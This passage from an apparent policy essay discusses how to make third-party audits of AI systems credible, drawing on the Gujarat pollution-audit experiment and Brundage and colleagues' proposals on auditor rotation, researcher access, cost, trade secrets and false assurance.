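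Assigning auditors addresses the conflict of interest most directly, and Gujarat's regulator has adopted the practice. But with only one notified body for emotion recognition in the whole EU, a regulator there would have no auditors to choose between. Duflo and colleagues also accept that yearly rotation would waste effort in complex fields, where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. Assignments of three or four years might suit AI better, with a different body doing the re-checks.

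Researchers with protected access could find problems that no paid auditor has a reason to look for. The DSA already gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms, and the Commission adopted the detailed rules in 2025. The AI Act gives them no comparable right to examine a hiring tool or a companion app. Brundage and colleagues propose a more modest legal "safe harbour" for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow accepted practice. This would help researchers who worry that a company might sue them or close their accounts, but it wouldn't give them access to data.

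Voluntary certification has the same problem as New York's audits, which some employers paid for and then declined to post. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts and clarifying how insurance covers AI risks, which would give companies a commercial reason to take part. A public employment service could, for instance, refuse to buy a CV-ranking tool without an outside audit, even though the AI Act requires only internal control.

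### Cost, delay, secrecy and false assurance

Reliable audits cost more than unreliable ones. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, including part of what factories spent on cleaning up, against benefits of about $7,300 from lower pollution, but they call these figures far from definitive. The benefit of not wrongly rejecting job applicants would be even harder to value. But the cheap audits in Gujarat were poor value, because factories paid 24,000 rupees for readings that the regulator didn't believe.

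Delay is a stronger objection for AI than for factories, because a chatbot can change several times during a single assessment. Brundage and colleagues would therefore review things that change slowly, such as a company's management, at intervals, run automated tests continuously, and start a new review after a major release or serious incident. An audit's conclusions would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. This sounds right for a product that changes weekly, but it is still a proposal and would need auditors who can respond within days.

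Companies also worry about trade secrets. Financial auditors and security testers routinely see confidential material, and notified bodies have a legal duty to protect it. For the most sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team examine it on the company's premises under a strict agreement. Some risk of a leak remains, particularly when staff move between auditors and AI companies, so Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for such moves.

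Secrecy is a stronger reason to limit what is published than to limit what an auditor can see. A provider could publish a shortened report and give the full one to the authorities. The shortened version would have to include the failures, since otherwise it would contain little more than favourable results.

The most serious objection is that a bad audit can be worse than none. Women accepted PIP implants that carried a CE mark. In Gujarat, the regulator believed the audits were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so factories paid for audits that protected nobody. Like the CE mark, a certificate on a biased face-matching system could give false reassurance, leading a stadium to skip tests it would otherwise have run.

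It would help if audit reports stated what the auditor examined, which of the provider's statements it took on trust, and when the conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale on which only the highest level could rule out serious deception, and that level is not yet possible for the largest AI companies. It may be easier to reach for a small firm with a single face-matching product, because an assessor could inspect all the training data and rerun the tests. Even then, a dishonest provider could show the assessor one version of the software and sell another, and someone would have to test the version in use to detect this.
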